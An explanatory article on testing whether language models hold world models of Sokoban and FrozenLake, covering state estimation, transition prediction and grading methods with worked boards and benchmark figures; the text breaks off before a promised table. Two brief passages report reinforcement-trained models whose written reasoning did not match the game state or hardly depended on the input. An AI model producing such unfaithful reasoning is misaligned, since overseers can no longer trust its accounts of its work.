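# Do Language Models Build World Models of Simple Games? State Estimation, Transition Prediction and Their Grading

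## Sokoban, FrozenLake and what it means to have a world model of a game

A world model is a representation of an environment's state together with a rule for how actions change that state. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and researchers disagree about whether they acquire world models or only reproduce patterns in text that look like such knowledge. Researchers often use small puzzle games as test cases. In a small game, unlike in most real environments, anyone can write down the complete state and all the rules, so a program can check a model's account of the board cell by cell.

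The term "world model" has an older use in machine learning. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) split a game-playing agent into a large network that learned to represent and predict its environment, and a small controller that learned to act using that network. The agent's world model is easy to locate because its designers built it as a separate part. A language model has no such part, so saying that it has a world model is a claim about what a single network learned in ordinary training. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition and that the findings so far are mixed.

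### The rules of the two games

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle from the early 1980s about a warehouse keeper. The player moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of walls and floor. Walking into a box pushes it one cell in the same direction if the cell beyond it is free. If a wall or another box is there, nothing moves. The player wins when every box is on a target.

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but never pull them, so some mistakes, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, are permanent. The player can make a puzzle unsolvable with a single push and still make another fifty legal moves.

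In the version of *Frozen Lake* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the player crosses a grid of ice from a start tile to a goal tile. The game ends when the player falls into a hole or reaches the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. By default the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A setting turns the slipping off.

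Whether the ice is slippery changes what a prediction test can measure. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that learn by playing, kept the ice slippery. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives its models the board as a picture, turned slipping off, so a predicted next position is either right or wrong. On slippery ice, a player in the middle of the board may land on any of three cells, and even a prediction based on perfect knowledge of the rules is right only a third of the time.

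### State, observation and belief

The standard description of such games is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it and its partially observed cousin from operations research to bear on how an agent should choose actions. An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions, here the four directions. P is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state:

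P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. In RAGEN's Sokoban, the reward is −0.1 for every action, +1 for a box on a target, −1 for a box off target, and +10 for finishing the puzzle. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σₜ γᵗrₜ.

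Sokoban involves no chance, so its transition function reduces to an ordinary function, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the game at that moment that affects what can happen next. In Sokoban, this means the positions of the walls, targets, boxes and player. If the game ends after a fixed number of moves, the state must also include the number of moves left, which a printed grid doesn't show.

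An observation is what the player gets to see of the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set O of possible observations and a function Ω(o | s), the probability of observing o when the true state is s. The agent no longer knows s. The best it can do is hold a belief b, a probability for every possible state, and revise it after each action a and observation o:

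b′(s′) = η · Ω(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action may have led. The factor Ω corrects that prediction using the new observation, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief is sufficient for optimal decisions, so an agent with the right belief can discard the rest of its history.

Gymnasium's 4 by 4 lake has the rows SFFF, FHFH, FFFH and HFFG (S for start, F for frozen, H for hole, G for goal). Suppose the player knows the map but cannot see their position, and learns only whether they have fallen in. Coordinates are (row, column), counted from zero. From (0,0) the player chooses Right. They may reach (0,1), slip down to (1,0), or slip up against the edge and stay where they are, with probability 1/3 each. They choose Right again. Prediction now spreads the belief over six cells and puts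 2/9 of it on the hole at (1,1). When the player learns that they have not fallen, correction removes the hole and rescales the other 7/9, which leaves 2/7 each on (0,0) and (0,1), and 1/7 each on (0,2), (1,0) and (2,0).

If a printed board shows everything in the state, the observation determines the state and the POMDP collapses into an MDP. This holds even on slippery ice, which makes the player's next position uncertain but leaves the current one visible. Small formatting choices, however, can hide part of the state. If the player's letter overwrites the target's, the reader has to remember the target while the player stands on it. Gymnasium's own observation for FrozenLake is a single number, the player's position. That is enough on a fixed lake the agent has crossed many times, but it doesn't show where the holes are on a newly generated one.

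Researchers disagree about whether Sokoban and FrozenLake are fully observable. *RAGEN* treats both games as MDPs, while *VAGEN* treats them as POMDPs, partly because its other tasks include walking through rooms with a first-person view, where much is out of sight. The POMDP label fits less well when the model is given an overhead picture of a whole Sokoban room, because nothing is hidden and a model that misplaces the box has misread the picture. The "belief" in *VAGEN* is also a single written description of the board, without probabilities.

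Either way there are two separate jobs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, write them as

Sₜ ~ P(Sₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ)  and  Sₜ₊₁ ~ P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

State estimation is working out the current state from the observations so far, while transition prediction is working out the next state from a given state and action. A model can be good at one and poor at the other.

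### A worked board

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives its models Sokoban as a string of characters, one line per row. The board below uses the same kind of notation: # for wall, _ for floor, P for the player, X for a box, O for a target and an asterisk for a box on a target. At the start, the player is at (2,2), the box at (3,2) and the target at (4,3).

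```
Start     Down      Left      Down      Right
######    ######    ######    ######    ######
#__###    #__###    #__###    #__###    #__###
#_P###    #__###    #__###    #__###    #__###
#_X#_#    #_P#_#    #P_#_#    #__#_#    #__#_#
#__O_#    #_XO_#    #_XO_#    #PXO_#    #_P*_#
######    ######    ######    ######    ######
```

The first move, Down, pushes the box from (3,2) to (4,2). Left and Down then move the player to (4,1), left of the box, without pushing it. Right pushes the box onto the target. No shorter solution exists because the box needs two pushes in different directions, and the player needs two steps between them to get into position.

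The player can also make this puzzle unsolvable. Left, Down, Down, Right brings the player underneath the box, and Up, Up then pushes the box to (1,2), where it has walls above it and to its right. To push it down, the player would have to stand inside the top wall, and to push it left, inside the wall at (1,3). After only one Up, the player could still have walked round to (1,2) and pushed the box back down.

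The board has eleven non-wall cells, so there are 11 × 10 = 110 ways to place one player and one box. With four actions for each arrangement, the complete transition function fits in a table of 440 entries. Some arrangements can't be reached from this start, so a table of only the reachable ones would be shorter.

### How models learn and how researchers score them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and each update reduces the loss −log p(τᵢ | τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁), which raises the probability of the token that follows. This objective rewards knowledge of a board only where that knowledge helps predict the text.

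Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, such as game transcripts in which the true next board follows every move, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts without needing to be shown the right moves. The game or a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

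Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and Chen and colleagues use the attempt to which the model gives the highest probability. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Before any game training, one of their small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved 16.3% of Sokoban boards at Pass@1 and 47.3% at Pass@8. If each attempt had an independent 16.3% chance of success on every board, eight attempts would have solved about three quarters of them. Even allowing for how the single attempt is chosen, the shortfall suggests that the model's successes are concentrated on some boards and that it has almost no chance on others.

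An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. In *VAGEN*, the game provides the true coordinates, and the judge checks whether the player's free-form description of the board matches them.

### Three claims under one name

The 2026 survey *World Models* defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. Applied to a language model playing a game, this can mean that the game's state is readable from the network's activations, that the model can describe the state and predict the next one in words, or that the model uses the state to choose actions. Each claim needs different evidence, and pattern matching can produce a false sign of each in a different way. Pattern matching here means getting right answers from surface regularities of the text without representing the state or applying the rules.

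*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition of the claim about activations. It considers a world w, the activations z that a network computes when it observes w, and a simplified description φ(w), such as "the box is at (3,2)". The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, recovers the description, so that g(z) = φ(w). Researchers look for g by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The definition covers only states and leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could satisfy it without representing what a push does.

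Pattern matching can also satisfy this criterion trivially. If the prompt contains the printed board, the X is already in the input, and a network that just passes characters along will have it in its activations. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could extract it directly from the input. They call it "emergent" only if no such function could extract it from the output, which rules out a network whose task is to print the board. On the worked board, a more telling experiment would give the model the opening position and the words "Down, Left", then look in its activations for a box at (4,2), which the text never gives as the box's location.

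After the first Down, a model that can state the board will answer that the player is at (3,2) and the box at (4,2), but so would a lookup table. Li and colleagues make this point with tic-tac-toe, where a table of move sequences could predict every board perfectly, yet few people would call it a model of the game. For the worked board, a table with the 440 entries would be enough. A cruder substitute is the rule "shift the P one cell in the named direction", which correctly predicts the two middle moves of the solution but fails on both pushes. It erases the box at the first Down and leaves it behind, or overwrites it, at the final Right.

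Fluent reasoning about the board can be hollow in another way. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that reinforcement learning can drive models into "template collapse", in which the reasoning text looks varied but hardly depends on the input. They split the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the text Z varies for the same input X. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the text reveals about which input produced it. Monitoring usually tracks H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero. The paper's check takes a batch of prompts and finds the prompt under which each piece of reasoning is most probable. With 64 prompts, the check matches fully collapsed reasoning to its own prompt 1.56% of the time, which is chance. Reasoning can pass this check and still be inaccurate, because descriptions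 can differ from board to board and all be wrong.

Using the state is a further step, since a network may represent the board accurately without using it in any later computation. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" only if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing the represented board would change the answer to match. A model may likewise write out a correct prediction and then choose its move by pattern matching, for example by following the rule "push the box towards the target" or repeating a memorised run of moves. The moves Down, Left, Down, Right solve the worked board even for a player who has never looked at it, but they fail if the board is flipped left to right.

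Winning a game therefore establishes none of the three claims. In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained one version of their agent to output moves without written reasoning, and it solved 57% of its Sokoban test puzzles. A version that reasoned freely also solved 57%, and one that had to describe the current board and predict the next reached 61%. So an agent can win most of these puzzles without stating the board, and we can't tell from its score whether it represents the board without writing it down or relies on habits. This result does not carry over to FrozenLake, where the same training without reasoning gave a success rate of 9%. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues observed that models rewarded only for success produced reasoning that did not match the actual state of the game.

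Losing doesn't settle whether a player has a world model either, since the player may know exactly what each push will do and still fail to look six moves ahead. Winning on many unfamiliar boards is better evidence, because a policy needs some information about the boxes and walls to tell the boards apart. But that information may be much less than the full state. On many one-box puzzles, knowing the direction from the box to the target would help a lot.

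## Testing whether a model knows the current state

In a state estimation test, the tester shows a model a board and asks where things are. The tester can ask for the whole board, the position of one object or the contents of one cell, and a program that stores the true board can check the reply.

How hard it is to identify the current state depends mainly on how the board is presented. If the board is printed as text, a model can copy it without working anything out, but to say where the box is, it has to work out the rows and columns from a single sequence of tokens. If the board is a picture, the model must also tell walls, boxes and floor apart before it can locate any of them. If the test instead gives the opening position and a list of moves, the model also has to predict the result of every move, so a wrong answer may come from a wrong prediction as well as from misreading the board.

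### One board, three answer formats

A tester could accept any of three descriptions of the worked board's starting position.

| Format | Answer | Work if the input is text | Work if the input is a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The box is directly below the player, and the target is below and to the right of the player. | Find three symbols and compare their positions | Recognise three objects and compare their positions |
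| Symbol grid | Six lines of six characters | Copy 36 characters | Identify all 36 cells and write them in order |
| Coordinate dictionary | player: (2,2), box: (3,2), target: (4,3) | Find three symbols and count rows and columns | Recognise three objects and count rows and columns |

The symbol grid is the easiest format for a printed board and the most laborious for a picture.

The sentence in the table is still true after the first move, Down, which shifts the player and the box one cell each and leaves the target below and to the right. A model could therefore write the same sentence for both boards without tracking the move. The dictionary would reveal that mistake, because two of its three entries change. But it omits the walls, so it doesn't show that a wall at (3,3) stops the player from pushing the box right.

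### Reading a printed board

*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) asks models questions about printed Sokoban and FrozenLake maps. Answering them requires no planning or knowledge of the rules. The Sokoban questions ask what occupies a cell, where an object is, what surrounds it, and where one object lies relative to another. On the worked board, the target's position relative to the box would be (1,1), meaning one cell right and one cell down.

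GPT-5 answered 98% of the Sokoban questions and 99% of the FrozenLake questions exactly right. GPT-4 scored 48% and 59%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 29% and 33%.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between kinds of question. On Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the contents of a cell correctly 96% of the time, but gave an object's coordinates correctly only 12% of the time and never described the surrounding cells correctly. A tester who asked only for names would have rated it almost level with GPT-5. A question about a cell's contents has few possible answers, and if the tester picks cells at random, "wall" is often a good guess. Walls fill 25 of the worked board's 36 cells.

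Hou and colleagues blame tokenization, which cuts text into tokens and often merges neighbouring characters. In the row `#_P###`, it may turn the last three walls into a single token, and a model can count columns across that token only if it has learned how many characters it contains. Models that write long reasoning can avoid this problem by spelling out a row one character at a time, as DeepSeek-R1 did on Gomoku boards. On the Sokoban questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and averaged 1,478 tokens per question. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such reasoning, scored 79% and averaged 331 tokens.

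However, Hou and colleagues compared models, not tokenizations, so their scores can't separate the effect of merged tokens from a general weakness at counting. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) varied the tokenization and found that merging helped. The models had to say which quadrant of a field of dots contained an X. When a space followed each dot, every dot became its own token; without spaces, up to 32 dots could share one. When the grid had no spaces and had lines through the centre, Anthropic's models were right almost 100% of the time and OpenAI's 80%. Adding centre lines to the spaced grid brought only a moderate gain. But a quadrant is a much coarser answer than a coordinate, and a token made of identical dots hides less than one that mixes walls, floor and the player. Whether merging helps or hurts probably depends on how exact the answer has to be.

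Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested newer models with GridProbe, a benchmark that presents the same Sokoban boards as text and as pictures. In one test, the model must give the row and column of a marked cell on a square board of 6 to 12 cells a side. The table shows the percentage of cells each model located correctly. The picture scores for Gemini and GPT are averages over four drawing styles, while those for the other models come from a single style.

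| Model | Text | Picture | Picture with numbered rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.1 | 99.2 | 89.7 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 83.3 | 23.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 81.2 | 29.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 11.2 | 82.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.6 | 5.8 | 28.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 13.3 |

The two proprietary models, from Google and OpenAI, locate cells on a printed board almost without error. The five open models range from fairly good to very poor, and their accuracy depends heavily on board size. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located 96.7% of the cells on 6 by 6 printed boards but 61.7% on 12 by 12 boards. When Zhang and colleagues printed row and column numbers around the board, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 24.6% to 54.2%. Both results suggest that the models miscount rows and columns.

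A test's coordinate convention can also produce low scores. GridProbe counts rows and columns from 1, so the box on the worked board is at [4,3]. SubTokenTest counts from 0 and puts the horizontal coordinate first, so the same box is at (2,3). The prompts explain the convention, but a model that has found the box can still fail by using the wrong convention to report its position.

In GridProbe's naming test, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct correctly named the contents of the marked cell in 62.1% of the pictures but only 27.5% of the boards printed as text. The text version marked the cell in a separate second grid, so the model first had to line up the two grids. When Zhang and colleagues put brackets around the character on the board itself, the model's score on text rose to 85.8%, higher than its score on pictures.

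### Reading a picture

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy at locating cells drops by 60 points when the board is shown as an image, and GPT-6.1's drops by nearly ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to errors in counting rows and columns. Adding numbers along the edge, without changing anything inside the board, restored most of the Qwen model's accuracy. Miscounting would also explain why 75% of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's wrong answers named a cell directly next to the right one.

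Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had trouble identifying what a cell contains as well as counting. It named the contents of the marked cell correctly in only 44.2% of pictures, where guessing would score 20%, and adding the numbers raised this only to 50.4%. Part of the difficulty may come from the test, which marks the cell with a large dot on top of the object.

GPT-6.1 also fell below its average on some kinds of board. In pictures of Sokoban, it located 95.0% of cells on 6 by 6 boards but 79.6% on 12 by 12 boards. In pictures of mazes with flat colours and no grid lines, it located 43.3%, and adding numbers along the edges raised this to 88.8%. A single figure for how accurately a model locates cells therefore means little without the board's size and drawing style.

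A single-cell score also overstates how often a model has the whole state right. Suppose a model places each object correctly 95% of the time, which is GPT-6.1's rate on 6 by 6 pictures. If its errors were independent, it would place the player, box and target of the worked board all correctly about 86% of the time. At Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's rate of 40.4% on boards of that size, it would do so about 7% of the time.

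Models seem to find pictures of text easier than pictures of shapes. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested how well three leading models could transcribe pictures of 15 by 15 grids without code or image-processing tools. One version marked filled cells with text symbols. Two others used filled squares, one with grid lines and one without. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better with the symbols, classifying 90.6% of cells correctly. Grid lines made little difference to the results with squares.

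Even the 90.6% accuracy overstates the model's ability, because empty cells are common and easy. Precision and recall for filled cells were both about 83%, which implies that roughly 28% of the cells were filled, so marking every cell empty would have scored about 72%. Most pictures of Sokoban show coloured tiles and figures, so they are closer to the squares than to the symbols.

Training can fix much of this. Zhang and colleagues trained only the part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that turns images into input for the language model, using 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of cells. Accuracy at locating cells rose from 23.3% to 90.8% in Sokoban pictures and from 27.1% to 95.4% in pictures of mazes, which the training never included. Since the language model itself was unchanged, it could already use information about positions that the image part had not been supplying.

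### What perplexity does and doesn't measure

Researchers who train game-playing agents often judge state estimation without asking the model anything about the board. One substitute is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(τᵢ | τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁) )

A model that guessed uniformly among K tokens at every step would have a perplexity of K.

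Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of game boards for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, another version of the paper that supplied the worked board's notation. They then added a line of plain text to each board, which they call "state estimation". The line gives the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in Sokoban, and lists the empty cells in Sudoku. The last two columns below give Pass@1, in per cent, after reinforcement learning with each version of the board.

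| Game | Possible values of a cell | Perplexity, board only | Perplexity, with added line | Pass@1, board only | Pass@1, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7 | 163.9 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 52.7 |
| FrozenLake | 6 | 187.1 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 27.6 |
| Sudoku | 5 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 |

Chen and colleagues compare the board-only perplexities with the number of values a cell can take, which they treat as the perplexity of a random guess. The model's perplexity is much higher than this baseline on all three boards, and more than twenty times as high on Sokoban. By contrast, its perplexity is 6.0 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in ordinary English, and 11.7 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

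The high numbers are good evidence that the training data contained few texts like these boards, but they are little evidence of whether the model can read one. A person can read back a random telephone number without being able to predict its next digit. Similarly, a model that had learned the Sokoban format perfectly still couldn't predict with certainty where the next box would be, and a model that assigned a low probability to every symbol might still locate each one correctly.

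The comparison with random guessing also mixes units, because perplexity is measured per token and the guess is per cell. If one token covers several cells, a uniform guess has a perplexity of 7 raised to the number of cells. At an average of about 2.6 cells per token, random guessing on Sokoban would itself have a perplexity of roughly 164. The perplexity of the raw board therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits it.

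The drop from 163.9 to 19.6 occurs because the coordinates add predictable words, such as "Player" and "is at", which lower the average surprise per token. It doesn't show that the grid became easier to read. The coordinates come after the grid in the prompt, and the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the coordinates can't make the grid's symbols less surprising.

The table gives a further reason for caution, because the game with the larger drop in perplexity had the smaller gain in Pass@1. Adding a line cut perplexity about twelvefold on FrozenLake and raised Pass@1 by 5.5 points. On Sudoku, it cut perplexity only about twofold but raised Pass@1 from zero to 39.1%.

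### When the game supplies the coordinates

On Sokoban, adding coordinates doubled the success rate, but only when combined with training. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 16.3% of boards without coordinates and 15.7% with them. Giving the model the box's exact position didn't help, so misreading the board can't have been its only problem at that stage. During training it evidently learned to connect coordinates with moves.

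The effect of coordinates also varied between models. After reinforcement learning, coordinates raised Sokoban Pass@1 from 21.2% to 31.6% for LLaMA3.2-1B-Instruct and from 16.9% to 20.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but lowered it from 31.4% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. Chen and colleagues report single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of the added line mattered or only its wording. They kept the template but replaced every coordinate with a random one, drawing new ones at each step. Training collapsed, with Pass@1 and Pass@8 fluctuating at a low level, whereas both rose steadily with correct coordinates. This rules out the possibility that any extra sentence about players and boxes would have helped.

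The collapse also suggests that the model was poor at reading the grid. The template still contains the correct printed board, so a model that could reliably find the player and the box on that board could have learned to ignore the false coordinates.

In these experiments, "state estimation" names a step that the model doesn't perform, because the game program works out the coordinates and supplies them. In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues use the same term for a description that the model has to write itself after looking at a picture. Only the second use matches the term's meaning in a POMDP. A gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment shows what a model can do once it has the positions, but not that it can find them.

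### When the model has to describe the board

Wang and colleagues compared three formats for the descriptions their agent writes, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images. The Sokoban rooms were 6 by 6 with one box, and the lakes were 4 by 4. The agent had at most three turns of up to three moves each. After reinforcement learning, these were the success rates in per cent:

| Format of the description | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
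|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 61 | 71 |
| Symbol grid | 49 | 49 |
| Coordinate dictionary | 28 | 63 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the background to interpret symbol layouts and that the coordinates it derives from a picture are noisy. The point about coordinates is plausible, since several small open models in GridProbe miscounted rows and columns in pictures. Ordinary sentences may do better because they tolerate imprecision. In *VAGEN*'s illustration of the formats, the sentence puts the target below the player, while the symbol grid puts it in the same row as the player, two cells to the right.

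But the table shows how often the agent won, not how often its descriptions were right. The agent used the same format to describe the current board and to predict the next one, so a bad format could have hurt either task. On Sokoban, the version that output moves without reasoning also solved about twice as many puzzles as the version that wrote dictionaries. Writing the dictionary evidently hurt performance, perhaps because the agent relied on wrong coordinates, or because it spent its training learning to produce them. Neither explanation would establish how accurately the agent had read the picture.

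On Sokoban, a version that described the current board in sentences but made no prediction solved 56% of puzzles, no better than the one that wrote nothing. This doesn't show whether the descriptions were accurate, because accurate ones may not have helped and inaccurate ones may not have hurt. On FrozenLake the same version reached 68%, far above the agent without reasoning, but an agent allowed to reason freely also reached 68%, so the gain there may have come from reasoning in general.

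GridProbe scores reading and playing separately, and the two scores can differ widely. On printed boards, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking locate cells about equally well, at 81.2% and 83.3%. When they play from text and get the updated board after every few moves, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct solves 0.4% of the levels and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solves 32.4%. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to read pictures of boards until it located every marked cell in the test, it solved one of 225 Sokoban levels.

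## Testing whether a model can predict what an action will do

In a transition prediction test, the tester gives a model a board and an action and asks what the board will look like afterwards. Checking the answer is as easy as in a state estimation test, but choosing the questions is harder. Most moves in Sokoban don't touch a box, and a model that knows nothing about boxes can correctly predict the result of those moves.

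### One move on the worked board

Six questions about the worked board cover nearly all the rules. The target is at (4,3) throughout.

| Player and box | Action | Cells that change | Rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) and (3,2), the start | Left | (2,2) becomes floor, (2,1) the player | The player moves one cell and leaves floor behind |
| (2,2) and (3,2), the start | Right | None | A wall stops the player |
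| (2,2) and (3,2), the start | Down | (2,2) becomes floor, (3,2) the player, (4,2) the box | Walking into a box pushes it |
| (3,2) and (4,2) | Down | None | A wall behind the box stops the push |
| (4,1) and (4,2) | Right | (4,1) becomes floor, (4,2) the player, (4,3) a box on a target | A box can cover a target |
| (4,3) and (3,2) | Right | (4,3) becomes the target again, (4,4) the player | A target stays in place when the player walks over it |

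To predict a free move, the model only has to check the next cell and update two cells, whereas a push requires checking two cells ahead and updating three. Walking into a wall and trying to push a box into one both leave the board unchanged, so a model that repeats the board by default predicts both outcomes correctly without having learned either rule.

The last question has no reliable answer in this notation, because the P hides the O while the player stands on the target. A separate symbol for a player on a target would fix this. The worked board also has only one box, so it can't test the rule that a second box stops a push.

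The complete transition table for this board has 440 entries, and the box is in the player's way in only 26 of them. From the eleven open cells, the player can try 44 steps, of which 18 run into a wall and 26 lead to another open cell. For each step, the box could be in any of the ten other open cells, so the player hits a wall in 180 entries, and in the other 260 the next cell is empty or holds the box. It holds the box in 26 of those 260. The push works in 12 of these entries, and a wall stops it in the other 14.

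If a tester drew questions at random from the table, a program that moved the player unless a wall was in the way, and never moved a box, would answer 94% correctly. A program that always repeated the current board would score 44%. With equal numbers of free moves, wall collisions, pushes and blocked pushes, both programs would score 50%. Testers should therefore balance these four cases or report them separately.

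### Why good reading doesn't guarantee good prediction

To predict the next board, a model needs to know the current one and apply a rule to it. It can read every cell of the starting board correctly and still apply the rule wrongly, for example by leaving the box at (3,2) when the player moves down.

The reverse is rarer. Suppose the model first works out the current board and then applies the rules to its own answer. Its chance of predicting the whole next board correctly is

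P(current board right) × P(rule applied correctly) + P(current board wrong) × P(the mistake disappears)

The last factor is usually small because a move changes at most three cells, so a mistake in any other cell carries over to the next board. A model that wrongly places the target at (4,4) before the move will probably still place it there afterwards.

A model can misread the current board and still predict the next one correctly. If the player is at (1,2) but the model places them at (1,1), it will still predict the result of Left correctly, because the real player moves to (1,1) and the wall keeps the misplaced player there. A model can also appear to predict the next board better than it reads the current one if the tester asks for coordinates of the current board but accepts a loose sentence about the next. A fair comparison uses the same boards and the same answer format for both tasks.

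### Predicting the result of a self-chosen action

In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues have their agent describe the current board, reason about what to do, predict the next board and then give its action, all in one reply. The agent therefore predicts only the result of the action it is about to take. Its prediction accuracy is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) c(s, a)

where d(s) is how often the agent reaches state s, π(a | s) is how often it chooses action a there, and c(s, a) is 1 if it predicts the result correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An action that the agent never chooses has no effect on the score.

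An agent that solves the worked board in four moves predicts the results of two pushes and two free moves. It never walks into a wall or tries a blocked push, so its world model could let boxes pass through walls and it would still get every prediction right.

When an agent is tested on moves it chooses itself, training narrows the range of questions further, because a better agent moves into walls less often and visits fewer unusual positions. Its prediction score may then rise because its moves have changed, even if it has learned nothing more about the rules. If the tester chooses the actions, including bad ones, the questions stay the same throughout training. Accuracy on self-chosen moves is still worth measuring, since the agent could use those predictions in play, but it can't show that the agent knows the transition function.

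### When one prediction covers several moves

The agent in *VAGEN* can make up to three moves in a turn, and its "next state" is the board after all of them. If it takes the first three moves of the worked solution in one turn, it has to predict the result of a push followed by two steps. If it has a 90% chance of predicting each move correctly and its errors are independent, it would predict the final board correctly 73% of the time. An agent with the same knowledge that made one move per turn would score 90%.

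Longer sequences of moves can be easier to predict. Up followed by Down returns the player to the starting position, so a model that just repeats the original board is right. When a prediction for three moves is wrong, the grader can't tell which move the model misunderstood. Testers can avoid both problems by asking about one move at a time, or they can at least report accuracy separately for one, two and three moves.

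### Scoring predictions on slippery ice

Suppose the player is at (2,1) on Gymnasium's 4 by 4 lake and chooses Right. If the ice is slippery, the player moves right to (2,2), slips up into the hole at (1,1) or slips down to (3,1), each with probability one third. The tester can ask the model for a probability q for each possible next state, instead of a single cell, and compare these with the true probabilities P.

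One suitable score is the expected log loss,

−Σ P(s′ | s, a) log q(s′)

which is lowest when q equals P. Another is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − q(s′)|, which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for an answer that puts all its probability on impossible outcomes. Since the tester knows the rules, both scores can be calculated exactly without simulating any slips. The table compares three possible answers.

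| Probability of (2,2), (1,1) and (3,1) | Chance that the best guess is right | Expected log loss | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1/3 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | Infinite | 0.67 |

A test that accepted only one cell would score all three answers the same, although the last comes from a model that doesn't account for the ice being slippery.

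The edges of the lake make good test cases. If the player chooses Up in the top left corner, both the intended move and a slip to the left run into the edge, so the player stays put with probability 2/3 and reaches (0,1) with probability 1/3. A model that has memorised that every action leads to three different cells with equal probability will get this wrong.

A tester can ask a language model to state its probabilities, or sample many answers and count how often each one occurs. The counts depend on the sampling settings as well as on what the model has learned.

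If slipping is turned off, as in *VAGEN*, the instructions must match the game. If the prompt described the tiles as slippery but the player always moved as directed, a model could reasonably predict a slip, and the grader would mark that prediction wrong.

### Next-state prediction in 35 games

General game playing is a research challenge in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. The rules are written in Game Description Language, a logical notation that a program can run. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) uses such descriptions to test four language models.

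In this notation, a state is a list of facts, and rules derive the facts of the next state. Any fact that no rule derives is false in the next state, even if it is true in the current one. A description of Sokoban would therefore need a rule that moves a pushed box and another that keeps an untouched box where it is, and a model has to apply both to predict the next state.

The researchers kept 35 of 86 game descriptions, favouring games with large states, games in which each move changes a lot, and games on which models had done unusually well, badly or unevenly in a preliminary test. In the basic task, the model received the complete rules, the current state and a move for each player. It had to return every fact of the next state without explanation, and one wrong or missing fact made the answer wrong. The researchers chose the moves, so this test avoids the weakness of *VAGEN*'s predictions.

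In other tasks, the model had to either work out the opening position from the rules and apply one or more moves to it, or list every legal move in a given position. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, averaged over the 35 games.

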